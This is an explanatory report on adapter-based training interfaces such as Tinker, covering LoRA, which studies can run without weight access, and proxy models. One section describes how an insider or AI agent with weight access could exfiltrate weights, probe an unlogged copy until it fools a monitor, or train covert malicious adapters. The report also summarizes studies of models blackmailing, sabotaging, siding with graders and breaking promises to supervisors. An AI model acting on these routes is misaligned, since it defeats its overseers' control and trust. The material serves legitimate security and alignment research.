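# Research that adapter-based training interfaces cannot carry

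## How an adapter-based training interface works and what it hides

An adapter-based training interface is a remote service that lets a researcher train a large language model without holding a copy of it. The researcher runs a training program on an ordinary computer, and the program uses a few network calls to train the model on the operator's servers. Training leaves the original model (the base model) unchanged and updates only an adapter, a small set of parameters that the server adds to it. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched one such service, Tinker, in October 2025.

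Earlier commercial training services ran a training method written by the provider on the customer's data. Tinker works at a lower level, letting users decide what each step computes and build most of the usual training methods from the same few calls. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports. In *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, it was most interested in the fact that users never get direct access to the model they are training. An AI lab could put the same kind of service between its own staff and its most capable model. How much of their research the staff could still do would depend on what can pass through the calls.

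### Weights, gradients and low-rank adaptation

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, which the model multiplies by one large matrix after another. The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The lists it produces along the way are its activations. Its final output is a probability for every token that might come next, and researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, the logprob.

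Training lowers a number called the loss. When the aim is to imitate a text, the loss for each token is the negative logprob of the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and if training raises the probability to 0.30, the loss falls to 1.20. The computer works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate the gradient, which gives, for every trained parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. A rule called the optimizer then converts the gradient into a change to each of those parameters. In full-weight training, every weight of the model is trained this way.

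Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves each original matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the researcher picks, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 entries each, so the researcher trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. The product $BA$ is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can change every entry of $W_0$, but not independently, because it is a sum of only 16 matrices, each a column of $B$ times the matching row of $A$.

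DantinoX's *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, the tutorial of a small training library, uses the same formula with the two letters swapped. The matrix nearer the output starts at zero, so the correction is also zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, from late 2025, omits the scaling factor and gives a default rank of 32 and a maximum of 128. For the matrix above, the maximum rank gives about a million trained numbers, or 6%.

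The case for training so few numbers is that most later training adds little information. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman (2025) notes that the leading models have more than a trillion weights and learned from tens of trillions of tokens, while later training uses far smaller datasets on narrower subjects. He argues that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record a megabit or a gigabit of new data. This argument weakens as the new dataset grows.

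Small as the adapter is, nobody can train it without the base model. Write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix $W$. The chain rule then gives the gradients of the two thin matrices:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G$$

$G$ depends on the activations that enter the layer and on a signal that travels back from the loss through all the later layers, including their base weights. Every training step therefore needs a machine that holds the entire base model, even if the step changes only a small number of parameters. In Tinker's design, that machine is the server.

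The split also lets many users share the same hardware. For an input $x$, the adapted layer computes $W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. The first term takes most of the computation and uses the same $W_0$ for every user of that base model, so a server can run many users' inputs through the base model together and then add each user's own small correction. Thinking Machines said in its launch announcement that it chose LoRA because several training runs can share one pool of computers, which lowers the cost.

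### One training step through Tinker's calls

Four calls do most of the work.

| Call | What the user's program sends | What the server does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Input tokens, target tokens, per-token numbers that the loss needs, the name of a loss | Runs the base model with the adapter, computes the loss, adds the gradient to a running total for the adapter | The logprob of each target token, and the loss |
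| `optim_step` | The learning rate and a few other settings | Moves the adapter's parameters, using the accumulated gradient | A response when the step is done |
| `sample` | A prompt, the number of answers wanted, limits such as maximum length | Generates text from the base model with the adapter | Tokens, with their logprobs |
| `save_state` | A name, and an expiry time if wanted | Stores a checkpoint (a saved copy) of the training state | The address of the checkpoint on the server |

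Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer chemistry questions in a certain style and has a few thousand good answers to train it on. The researcher's program downloads the model's tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, and prepares each example locally. It gives every answer token a weight of 1 in the loss and every question token a weight of 0, so that the model learns only to produce the answers. It sends a batch of examples with `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and repeats. Occasionally it calls `sample` to check the model's answers and `save_state` so that a crash doesn't erase the whole run.

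The gradient does not need to reach the researcher's computer. In the example code in *TrainingClient*, Tinker's reference page for the training calls, the program queues `optim_step` before it receives the result of `forward_backward`. The documentation is slightly inconsistent about what that result contains. *TrainingClient* lists outputs, loss "and gradients", while Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker*, which itemizes the outputs, lists only logprobs and the loss. The itemized list is probably correct. Even if it is not, any gradients returned would be the adapter's, since the server accumulates no others.

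Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, uses the same calls in a different order. The program first calls `sample` to get several answers to each question. It scores them itself, for instance by running a test on the code that the model wrote, and converts the scores into advantages, numbers that are positive for answers to encourage and negative for answers to discourage. Then it sends the answers back through `forward_backward`. One complication is that the model that generated an answer and the model in training may give slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, because the two run on different software or because training has moved on in the meantime. The built-in `importance_sampling` loss corrects for the difference:

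$$L = -\sum_t \frac{p_\theta(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,A_t$$

Here $q$ is the probability at sampling time, $p_\theta$ is the current probability, and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. The user's program supplies the advantages and the old logprobs, and the server supplies the new logprobs. The user also keeps the scoring code, the test environment and the rule for turning scores into advantages, which is why a lot of reinforcement learning research can be done without direct access to the model.

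Users who want a loss that Tinker doesn't have can write one. The method for this, `forward_backward_custom`, shows very plainly what the interface lets through. Accepting a stranger's code and running it next to the weights would be an obvious security hole, and Tinker never does so. The server first runs the model forward and returns the logprobs $\ell_t$ of the target tokens. The user's machine computes the loss from them, along with the slope of the loss with respect to each logprob, and sends the slopes back. The server then completes the calculation:

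$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t}\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta}$$

Computing the first factor on the right requires only the user's function, and computing the second requires only the model. If the loss is the sum of the squared logprobs, for example, a token with a logprob of −1.39 has a slope of −2.77, and the server needs no other information about the user's loss at that token. The resulting gradient is exact. Thinking Machines says the method takes 1.5 times the arithmetic of an ordinary call and up to three times as long. The first figure makes sense for LoRA, which computes no gradients for the base weights. The backward pass therefore takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so adding a second forward pass raises the total from two units of work to three.

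The trick has many uses. For example, a loss can combine several texts, so researchers can train on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other, as direct preference optimization and similar methods require.

### The documented limits

The decomposition works because the loss depends on the model only through the logprobs. A researcher therefore can't use it to penalize a pattern of activations in a middle layer, because the activations never leave the server. By May 2026 the reference page for the custom loss listed a setting for the type of input the loss receives, which was not in the December 2025 version of Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*. The setting accepted only logprobs. Thinking Machines may have been planning to allow other inputs, or the setting may just be tidy programming.

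Tinker also trains only LoRA adapters. In late 2025 the company listed two features that it expected to add, image input and full fine-tuning (its name for full-weight training). It has since added image input. In May 2026 the front page of the documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, still described the service as LoRA "not full fine-tuning" and no longer included the list of planned features. As of late November 2026, the recent entries in the changelog, Thinking Machines' *What's new*, list new models, a new loss and a new optimizer, but no full-weight training. Tinker's calls don't require LoRA. Redwood Research thought that they could easily support full-weight training if the service stopped batching different users' runs together.

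Tinker users can choose between two optimizers, both of them the operator's code, but have no documented way to submit their own. For a long time `optim_step` ran only AdamW, a standard optimizer that scales each parameter's step by a running record of its past gradients, and users could set its learning rate and a few other constants. By November 2026 Thinking Machines had added Dimuon, which it designed for LoRA, so older descriptions of Tinker as an AdamW-only service are out of date. In the company's own tests, Dimuon reached a lower loss in fewer steps than AdamW when the model learned from examples, and did about equally well in reinforcement learning. Dimuon needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times larger than AdamW's, and users have to select it when they create the training client.

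Tinker's set of built-in losses has also grown from the original three. By August 2026, the menu beside Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* had five, plus the custom option, and the changelog has since listed an experimental one for reinforcement learning runs that become unstable. These additions save users time more than they expand the range of losses available, because users could already write many losses by hand.

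A user picks the base model by name from a list and can't alter its design. The call that describes the current model returns an identifier, the base model's name and the adapter's rank. None of the training calls returns the base model's weights or activations. The documentation's index of data types also has no entry whose name suggests activations, though it has entries for tokens, images, logprobs, checkpoints, bills and audit logs.

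Users can normally download the adapter itself. It can't generate text without its base model, but one of its two thin matrices has the height of the matrix they correct, and the other has its width. A file of adapters for all layers therefore reveals the number and dimensions of those layers. A lab that wants to keep its architecture secret would have to keep the adapters on the server too.

### Saving labour and withholding weights

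Most of Tinker's customers can get the hidden weights themselves, because they train open-weight models, which anyone may download, from developers such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot. They pay to avoid the work of running the training themselves. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the alternative as hiring an infrastructure team, finding processors and debugging failed runs, and the first users as researchers who knew how to train models but wanted to avoid all that. Customers who need activations can download the base model and their adapter and run both on their own machines, so the limits of the interface are only an inconvenience to them.

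That workaround isn't available with a protected model, one whose weights a lab wants to keep from most of its own researchers and AI agents. Tinker briefly worked this way. When Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) appeared on 5 November, customers could already train the new 594-billion-parameter model and sample from it, but its weights stayed closed pending outside safety tests. Customers couldn't download their checkpoints until the weights came out later that month. The company was following a policy of staged release, which it adopted because nobody can take back a published model. This is a small case, and the closed period was short, but it shows a commercial service supporting ordinary training work on a model that its users could not copy.

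It is harder to say whether the large labs already work this way internally. Thinking Machines says it launched Tinker to offer everyone the training interface that "frontier labs use internally". A year earlier, Redwood Research's informed guess was that 90% of the frontier-lab researchers whose work involves fine-tuning did it with scripts on machines that had access to the weights. Both could be true, because a lab can give its researchers convenient calls such as `forward_backward` and `optim_step` and still run them on a machine where the same researchers can open the weight files. The calls provide protection only if the weights are behind a boundary that users can't cross, where only the operator's code runs. The idea doesn't depend on Thinking Machines' servers. In a call for community projects, *Tinker* (2025), the company invited people to build self-hosted versions of the interface.

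The most obvious reason for a lab to want such a boundary is to prevent theft. A researcher whose script can run arbitrary computation on the weights can also save a copy. The files are large, but Redwood Research points out that machine learning work routinely produces large files, and that a thief could split the weights into fragments and take them out one by one.

Someone with access to the weights can do serious harm without stealing them, by running the model on the lab's own computers outside the systems that record its use. They could use it for something catastrophic, perhaps after fine-tuning it in private. If the lab uses the same model as a monitor to watch for dangerous actions, they could also try inputs on an unlogged copy until one fools it, and only then act. When every training step and sample has to go through a server, the lab can at least record them all. These arguments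 apply to AI agents as much as to people. An agent that does research with direct access to the weights has the same opportunities as a disloyal employee, and a lab may come to run far more agents than it has employees.

The boundary doesn't make a lab safe. A user could attack the server, although Redwood judges a server with a narrow set of calls much easier to defend than weights that many researchers can load. More subtly, someone could use the permitted calls to train bad behaviour into an adapter with data that looks harmless to monitors, which is called covert malicious fine-tuning. Redwood considered it an open question whether a lab could prevent or detect this. Redwood argues that even if one researcher in ten still needed the weights themselves, the lab would gain a lot from the interface, because it could concentrate its scrutiny on that one.

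## How to tell whether a study fits the interface

A lab that moved its protected model behind such an interface would have to decide, project by project, who still gets the weights. The subject of a project is a poor guide. Two teams may both study how a model learns to cheat on tests, one by training adapters and reading what the model writes, the other by searching its activations for signs of intent, and only the second team has a problem. Three questions about the work itself are more useful:

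1. What does the study change? It may be an adapter, all the weights, the computation itself, the rule that turns gradients into updates, or the number format that holds the weights.
2. What must the researcher read? Text and logprobs pass through the interface. Activations, gradients and weights do not.
3. Must the study use the protected model, or will a proxy model do, meaning a smaller, older or less trained one?

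### Four outcomes

A study fits the interface if it changes at most an adapter and the researcher reads only text and logprobs. An example is on-policy context distillation, one of the projects that Thinking Machines suggested to Tinker users in November 2025. It trains a model to behave without instructions as it does with several pages of them. The model writes an answer without the instructions, and the researcher's program then gets the logprobs of the same answer with the instructions in front of it. Tokens that the instructions make more likely get a positive advantage, the others get a negative one, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses these advantages to update the adapter. The researcher can use the protected model, so there is no need to decide whether a proxy would be adequate.

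Other studies need only one operation that the interface lacks. Tinker can't train every weight of a model, but a server could do so without showing the user any of them. Together AI's *API Reference*, the manual for a cloud company's training server, describes Tinker-style calls in which a session can be either LoRA or full-weight. A researcher who needs one score computed from the activations could use a server-side job, which runs beside the weights and returns only its result. These studies fit the interface with an extension. An extension is acceptable only if the operator can check the operation once and reuse it, and if the output contains too little information to rebuild the model. Handing out activations in bulk would fail the second condition. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) warn that someone with comprehensive access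 to activations can approximately infer the weights without much difficulty.

A study doesn't fit the interface if the researcher's own code has to run on the model's internals, often in a new version every few hours. This is often true of research on architectures, optimizers and number formats, and of exploratory work on activations. Researchers can run such a study on a proxy model whose weights they can get, if the proxy is a good enough substitute. Otherwise, they need the original model's weights.

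Redwood Research sorted AI labs' work similarly. It expected the interface to support most research on reinforcement learning algorithms, training environments and how training affects a model's personality. It assigned performance engineering, pretraining and new optimizers to small models or early checkpoints. It identified the study of model internals as the main type of research that needs the best models' weights. It was less sure about quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, because it may be important to do that research on the exact model a lab will deploy.

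### The forms of access that Tinker supplies

Bucknall and Trager's list of 19 forms of access works well as a checklist for what a study changes in a model and what its researchers read from it. They wrote it to find out what outsiders need from companies that keep their models behind an interface, and applied it to 66 safety papers. The checklist includes attention patterns, which record how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones, and the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

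| Category | Form of access | Does Tinker supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Basic sampling | Yes |
| | Logits and probabilities | Logprobs of generated and prompt tokens, and of the top candidates at each prompt position |
| | Sampling algorithms | A few settings, such as temperature |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised | Yes, on an adapter |
| | Custom loss | On an adapter, if the loss depends only on logprobs |
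| | Reinforcement learning | Yes, on an adapter |
| Inspecting | Parameters | Only the user's adapter |
| | Activations and attention patterns | No |
| | Gradients | No |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | No |
| | The user's own function on any of these | No |
| Modifying | Parameters | Only by training an adapter |
| | Activations and attention patterns | No |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | No |
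| | The user's own function on any of these | No |
| Supporting information | Training data | No |
| | Snapshots from training | Only of the user's own runs |
| | Model families | Yes, in several sizes and stages of training |
| | Model information | Name, architecture identifier, tokenizer |

When Bucknall and Trager checked the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023, none of them offered a custom loss or reinforcement learning, and OpenAI showed the logprobs of at most five candidate tokens. Tinker now provides the missing fine-tuning access, but only for adapters. Interfaces still offer almost nothing in the inspecting and modifying categories.

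Some of the partial entries allow more than they appear to. Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* documents no way to submit a new sampling algorithm, but a researcher can build one by fetching the most likely tokens for one position at a time and choosing among them locally. This requires a network call for every token. Bucknall and Trager count freezing parts of a model as a kind of custom fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines' *Parameters* lists switches that come close to this by letting users decide whether the attention layers, the feed-forward layers between them and the output layer get adapters.

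Version 0.38.0 of Tinker's client library marks the setting for a custom loss's input type as deprecated because the loss always receives logprobs, so support for activations doesn't seem to be planned. The same version describes custom losses that the server runs in a single pass, apparently an exception to the rule that users' code stays off the servers.

Gradients are a borderline case, because in principle a user could work out the adapter's gradient from one update. AdamW's first step changes a parameter with gradient $g$ by

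$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

where the user sets both the learning rate $\eta$ and the constant $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $|g|$, the step is nearly proportional to $g$. One of the adapter's thin matrices starts at zero, so after a single step its downloaded values are the gradient, up to scale and rounding. The base model's own gradients stay hidden, apart from the narrow slice that the adapter picks up. An operator who keeps adapters on the server closes this route.

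Supporting information matters, but it doesn't have to come through the interface, since a lab can give its staff a data sheet. Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and who learned after publication that the model had had no such training.

### Sorting the studies of 2026

Studies that train no models are the easiest to classify. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They couldn't do both, and the researchers measured which goal they sacrificed. The researchers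 also varied the prompts, roles and communication channels, and read the transcripts. The study requires only sampling and a program on the researcher's side that passes messages and runs the agents' tools.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) involved a great deal of training, but the interface can carry it because in nearly every experiment the researchers varied the training data and read the model's answers. They wanted to stop Claude, Anthropic's AI model family, from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, worked at least as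 well. The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by reinforcement learning.

A study that trains a model on documents fits the interface only if the adapter can hold what the documents teach and the server offers the model as it was before chat training. Some of the datasets ran to tens of millions of tokens. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) needs a model from before chat training because it trains on documents about the model's intended values after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. Tinker has such models, and Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* recommends them for research.

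There is some evidence that adapters are large enough. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 20 million tokens of invented documents with a rank-32 adapter, and its behaviour shifted strongly. They were asking whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, over its users and developers. In one copy's documents the grader prefers some habit, such as double quotes in code, and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the first copy shows the habit in a share $p$ of its answers and the second copy in a share $q$, the measure is the difference between their log-odds:

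$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

This project has to be judged in two parts. To test the method, the team used Tinker to build models that try to please a known party, so that part plainly fits. They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Here they updated all the weights, in 36 separate runs per checkpoint for the coding habits alone. Done this way, the second part needs the interface extended to full-weight training and a server that offers the old checkpoints. An adapter might have been enough, since the method worked with adapters on the open models.

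Anthropic's work on the internals of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, could not run on Tinker at all. Anthropic used linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations, and found that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. Anthropic also steered the model by shifting its activations away from its representation of the grader as it ran, which changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This work requires three capabilities from the checklist, namely reading activations, running functions on them and modifying them. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activation values, so a finished probe could become a server-side job. Finding out what to probe for, and in which layers, is more open-ended.

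| Study | What it changes | What the researchers read | Must it use the protected model? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Prompts and team structure | Text | Yes: results differ widely between models | Fits |
| Kutasov and colleagues | The model's behaviour, probably within reach of an adapter | Text | Only for the final check | Fits |
| Højmark and colleagues, test models | An adapter | Text | No | Fits |
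| Højmark and colleagues, o3 checkpoints | All the weights | Text | Yes: the training run is the subject | Fits with an extension |
| Anthropic's probes and steering on Fable 5 | Activations | Activations | Yes: the claim is about this model | Needs the weights, except for finished probes |

None of these studies moves to a proxy model, but some engineering work does. Performance engineers want a model to run faster, and its speed depends mostly on the size of its matrices and very little on the values in them. An early checkpoint has matrices of the same size, so it gives similar timings, and a thief would gain much less from stealing it.

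### When a proxy model misleads

Redwood counted weights as dangerous only if the model was more capable than those available in October 2025, so researchers can still use fairly strong models as proxies. Labs can also deliberately train a closely related model. Thinking Machines, for example, released Inkling alongside a preview of Inkling-Small, a lighter model trained with a similar recipe. A difference in results between two such models has fewer possible explanations.

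An older model is sometimes the better subject. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the models that Kutasov and colleagues mostly used, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test. The methods also seem to work on later models. Anthropic applied them to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, although it changed other parts of training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

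The usual objection to proxies is that small models lack the ability being studied. Researchers raised it in seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews. One gave the example of variable binding, in which the user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then keeps talking about x and y. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, and the interviewee wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism behind something a model couldn't do. Another said that the models their lab could easily run on its own hardware were completely inadequate for some projects, and that the best downloadable ones were borderline.

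Twelve interviews is a small sample, and the examples are dated. Outside researchers also faced a harder problem than a lab's own staff would, because they had to compare a commercial model with whatever they could download, while a lab can use its own model from last year. But if the newest model is the first to do something, even a lab has no older model that can stand in for it. Interpretability researchers could mostly ignore this in 2023, because their techniques were too immature for the largest models and they worked on toy models, some with a single layer. The probes on Fable 5 suggest that they can no longer ignore it.

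A proxy model that can do the whole task may still lead to the wrong conclusion, and this is harder to notice than a missing ability. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than single agents' programs did. The difference was about 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1, 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. A researcher who used Sonnet 4.6 as a proxy would have concluded that teams are about as safe as single agents.

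Correcting for capability wouldn't have helped. On the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The remedy transferred better than the size of the problem, since giving one agent authority over safety, together with a written safety specification, was the most reliable fix on both tasks. Someone who worked only with Opus 4.6 on the sepsis task would have badly underestimated the danger for Mythos Preview but still chosen the right fix.

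Early checkpoints can mislead because later training creates the trait under study. Højmark and colleagues put o3 checkpoints in a situation where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then break the promise to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one, although both come from the same run of the same model. For the trend on coding habits, the team examined several possible explanations, including that the early checkpoint absorbed the documents less well, and none accounted for it. Small proxies are also risky for studying new optimizers, because an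 optimizer's advantage can change with scale.

Some of these failures can be detected in the proxy results. If a proxy scores near 0% or 100% on a task, it has little room to show an effect, so a null result is weak evidence. An effect that changes across proxy sizes or checkpoints is a reason not to extrapolate. But agreement between proxies doesn't show that a larger model will behave the same way. On the sepsis task, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 roughly agreed with each other, and both were far from Mythos Preview.

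A finding from a proxy can be checked dependably only on the protected model itself, and the interface allows part of that check. A researcher can study activations in the proxy, then run the same prompts or train the same adapter on both models and compare their outputs. If the models behave differently, the finding may not apply to the protected model. If they behave alike, the finding is more credible but still not certain, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Højmark and colleagues designed their method around this difficulty. A model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to serve its developer act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Studies of why the protected model acts as it does therefore have the strongest case for access to its weights.

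## Changes to the model's architecture

A model's architecture is the sequence of operations that turns its input into its output. It determines how many layers the model has, how each layer combines information from different tokens, and which matrices the model multiplies by. Researchers change it to make models learn faster, use less compute or handle longer texts. They can do almost none of this work on a protected model through an adapter-based training interface, because the operator writes the forward pass (the computation from input to output) and users can only adjust numbers inside it.

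### The fixed forward pass

Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig* lists five settings for the adapter: the rank, a random seed, and three switches for which kinds of layer get an adapter. None of these settings adds a new kind of layer, and users can't send code for one to the server.

The arithmetic of LoRA imposes the same limit. Adding the correction $BA$ to a weight matrix gives another matrix of the same shape, and Thinking Machines describes the merged result as "an ordinary model". However long the training lasts, the merged model has the old architecture with different weights.

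Even small changes can fall outside this limit. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a gate that Qiu and colleagues added to attention, the part of each layer that passes information between tokens:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

$Y$ is the set of numbers to be gated, $X$ is the signal that controls the gate, and $W_\theta$ is a new matrix. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At the average gate value of about 0.12, an entry of 2 shrinks to 0.24. The gate cut the share of attention going to a text's first token from 47% to under 5% and let researchers train at higher learning rates without instability. The production model Qwen3-Next now includes the gate. An adapter can't reproduce the gate because it adds a linear function of a matrix's input to that matrix's output, whereas the gate multiplies the output by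 a factor that changes with the input.

Adapter-based interfaces also provide no way to add a memory module or a new rule for routing tokens among experts (the alternative blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token). Researchers can't use them to build models whose weights are mostly zero, a design meant to let people understand how the models work.

These interfaces can't support new adapter designs either, for the same reason. Researchers who have the weights can use Hugging Face's adapter library to choose which matrices to adapt, apply dropout (randomly switching off some inputs during training), or retrain whole modules alongside the adapter. Tinker has no settings for any of this. An adapter that multiplied instead of adding would need new server code for both training and sampling. Operators don't support even ordinary LoRA on every module. Together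 AI lists the modules that accept it for each model, and doesn't allow adapters on the experts in some of its mixture-of-experts models.

Users cannot get around the restriction with a custom loss. Even a loss function that runs on Tinker's servers starts after the forward pass ends and, according to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, is not allowed to contain neural network modules. Users can still build things around the model, but the computation between the prompt and the logprobs stays the same. For example, a program on their own machine can look up documents and add them to the prompt as a kind of memory, or send each question to one of several adapters.

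### How DeepSeek put sparse attention into a trained model

Some architecture research modifies a model that has already been trained. For example, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and published the method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

In ordinary attention, each token compares itself with every earlier token, so a text twice as long needs about four times the work. DeepSeek wanted each token to attend to only 2,048 earlier ones. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that the model had trained on, that is 1.6% of them. To choose the 2,048, DeepSeek added a small component called a lightning indexer, which gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

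$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

The model computes the vectors $q_{t,j}$ and the numbers $w_{t,j}$ from the current token, and the vector $k_s$ from the earlier token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads (the parallel units that $j$ counts) and can use 8-bit numbers. The main attention then runs on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

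An untrained indexer would pick tokens more or less at random, so DeepSeek first trained it on its own. In this warm-up stage the model kept its full attention, and DeepSeek froze every parameter outside the indexer. For each token, it added up the main attention scores across all heads and scaled them to sum to 1. The result was a target distribution $p_t$ over the earlier tokens, which the indexer learned to match:

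$$L^I = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{Softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions agree. If the main attention gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the indexer gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. The warm-up took 1,000 steps of 16 long sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens in total.

DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained all the parameters for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences, a total of 943.7 billion tokens. That is about 2% of the 45 trillion pretraining tokens that Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) reports for a model of 975 billion parameters. The main model learned only from predicting the next token, while the indexer learned only from matching the main attention, now over the selected tokens. DeepSeek kept the indexer's loss from changing the rest of the model.

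| Step | What it needs | Would a Tinker-like interface accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an indexer to the attention layers | New parameters and new operations | No |
| Train the indexer on the frozen model | A loss computed from attention scores | No |
| Restrict attention to 2,048 tokens | A different forward pass | No |
| Train everything on 943.7 billion tokens | Full-weight training, with a second loss for the indexer | No |
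| Post-train the converted model | Data, rewards, losses computed from logprobs | Mostly, with an adapter, once the server runs the new architecture |
| Compare its answers with the old model's | Sampling | Yes |

The warm-up stage comes closest to fitting an adapter service, since both train a small add-on while the base model stays frozen. But this add-on isn't a correction to an existing matrix, and its loss depends on attention scores. In Tinker's method for custom losses, the user's machine sends back the slope of the loss with respect to each logprob. That method would be hard to extend to attention scores. A sequence of 131,072 tokens has about 8.6 billion token pairs, so the server would have to send out that many scores per layer and receive as many slopes. The scores are also activations, which the operator wants to keep on the server.

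In post-training, DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, used them to generate data for the final model, and then did a long reinforcement learning run. Most of its adjustments to the reinforcement learning loss use only logprobs and rewards. One exception is needed because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so that training updates parameters that had no part in the answer. DeepSeek recorded which experts were chosen during sampling and forced the same choices during training, which it found crucial for stability. The documented arguments for Tinker's training calls don't include such a record. An operator could replay the choices on the server, but a user couldn't have invented the technique through Tinker.

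The converted model did about as well as the old one on standard benchmarks and in users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The experimental release with the new attention scored four points higher than the old model on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek also reported a significant speedup on long texts.

Developers have kept using the design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a lightning indexer in 21 of its 41 global attention layers, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar warm-up for converting full-attention models through continued pretraining. Some researchers are now trying to reduce the indexer's own computation, which still grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes that layers reuse one another's selections,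 which again changes the forward pass.

### What an adapter can repair

An older conversion shows that LoRA can do part of the job. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, replaced the standard attention of Llama and Mistral models with a cheaper kind called linear attention. Standard attention weighs an earlier token $i$ by an exponential of the match between two vectors, the current token's query $q_n$ and the earlier token's key $k_i$. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two learned functions:

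$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \phi_q(q_n) \cdot \phi_k(k_i)$$

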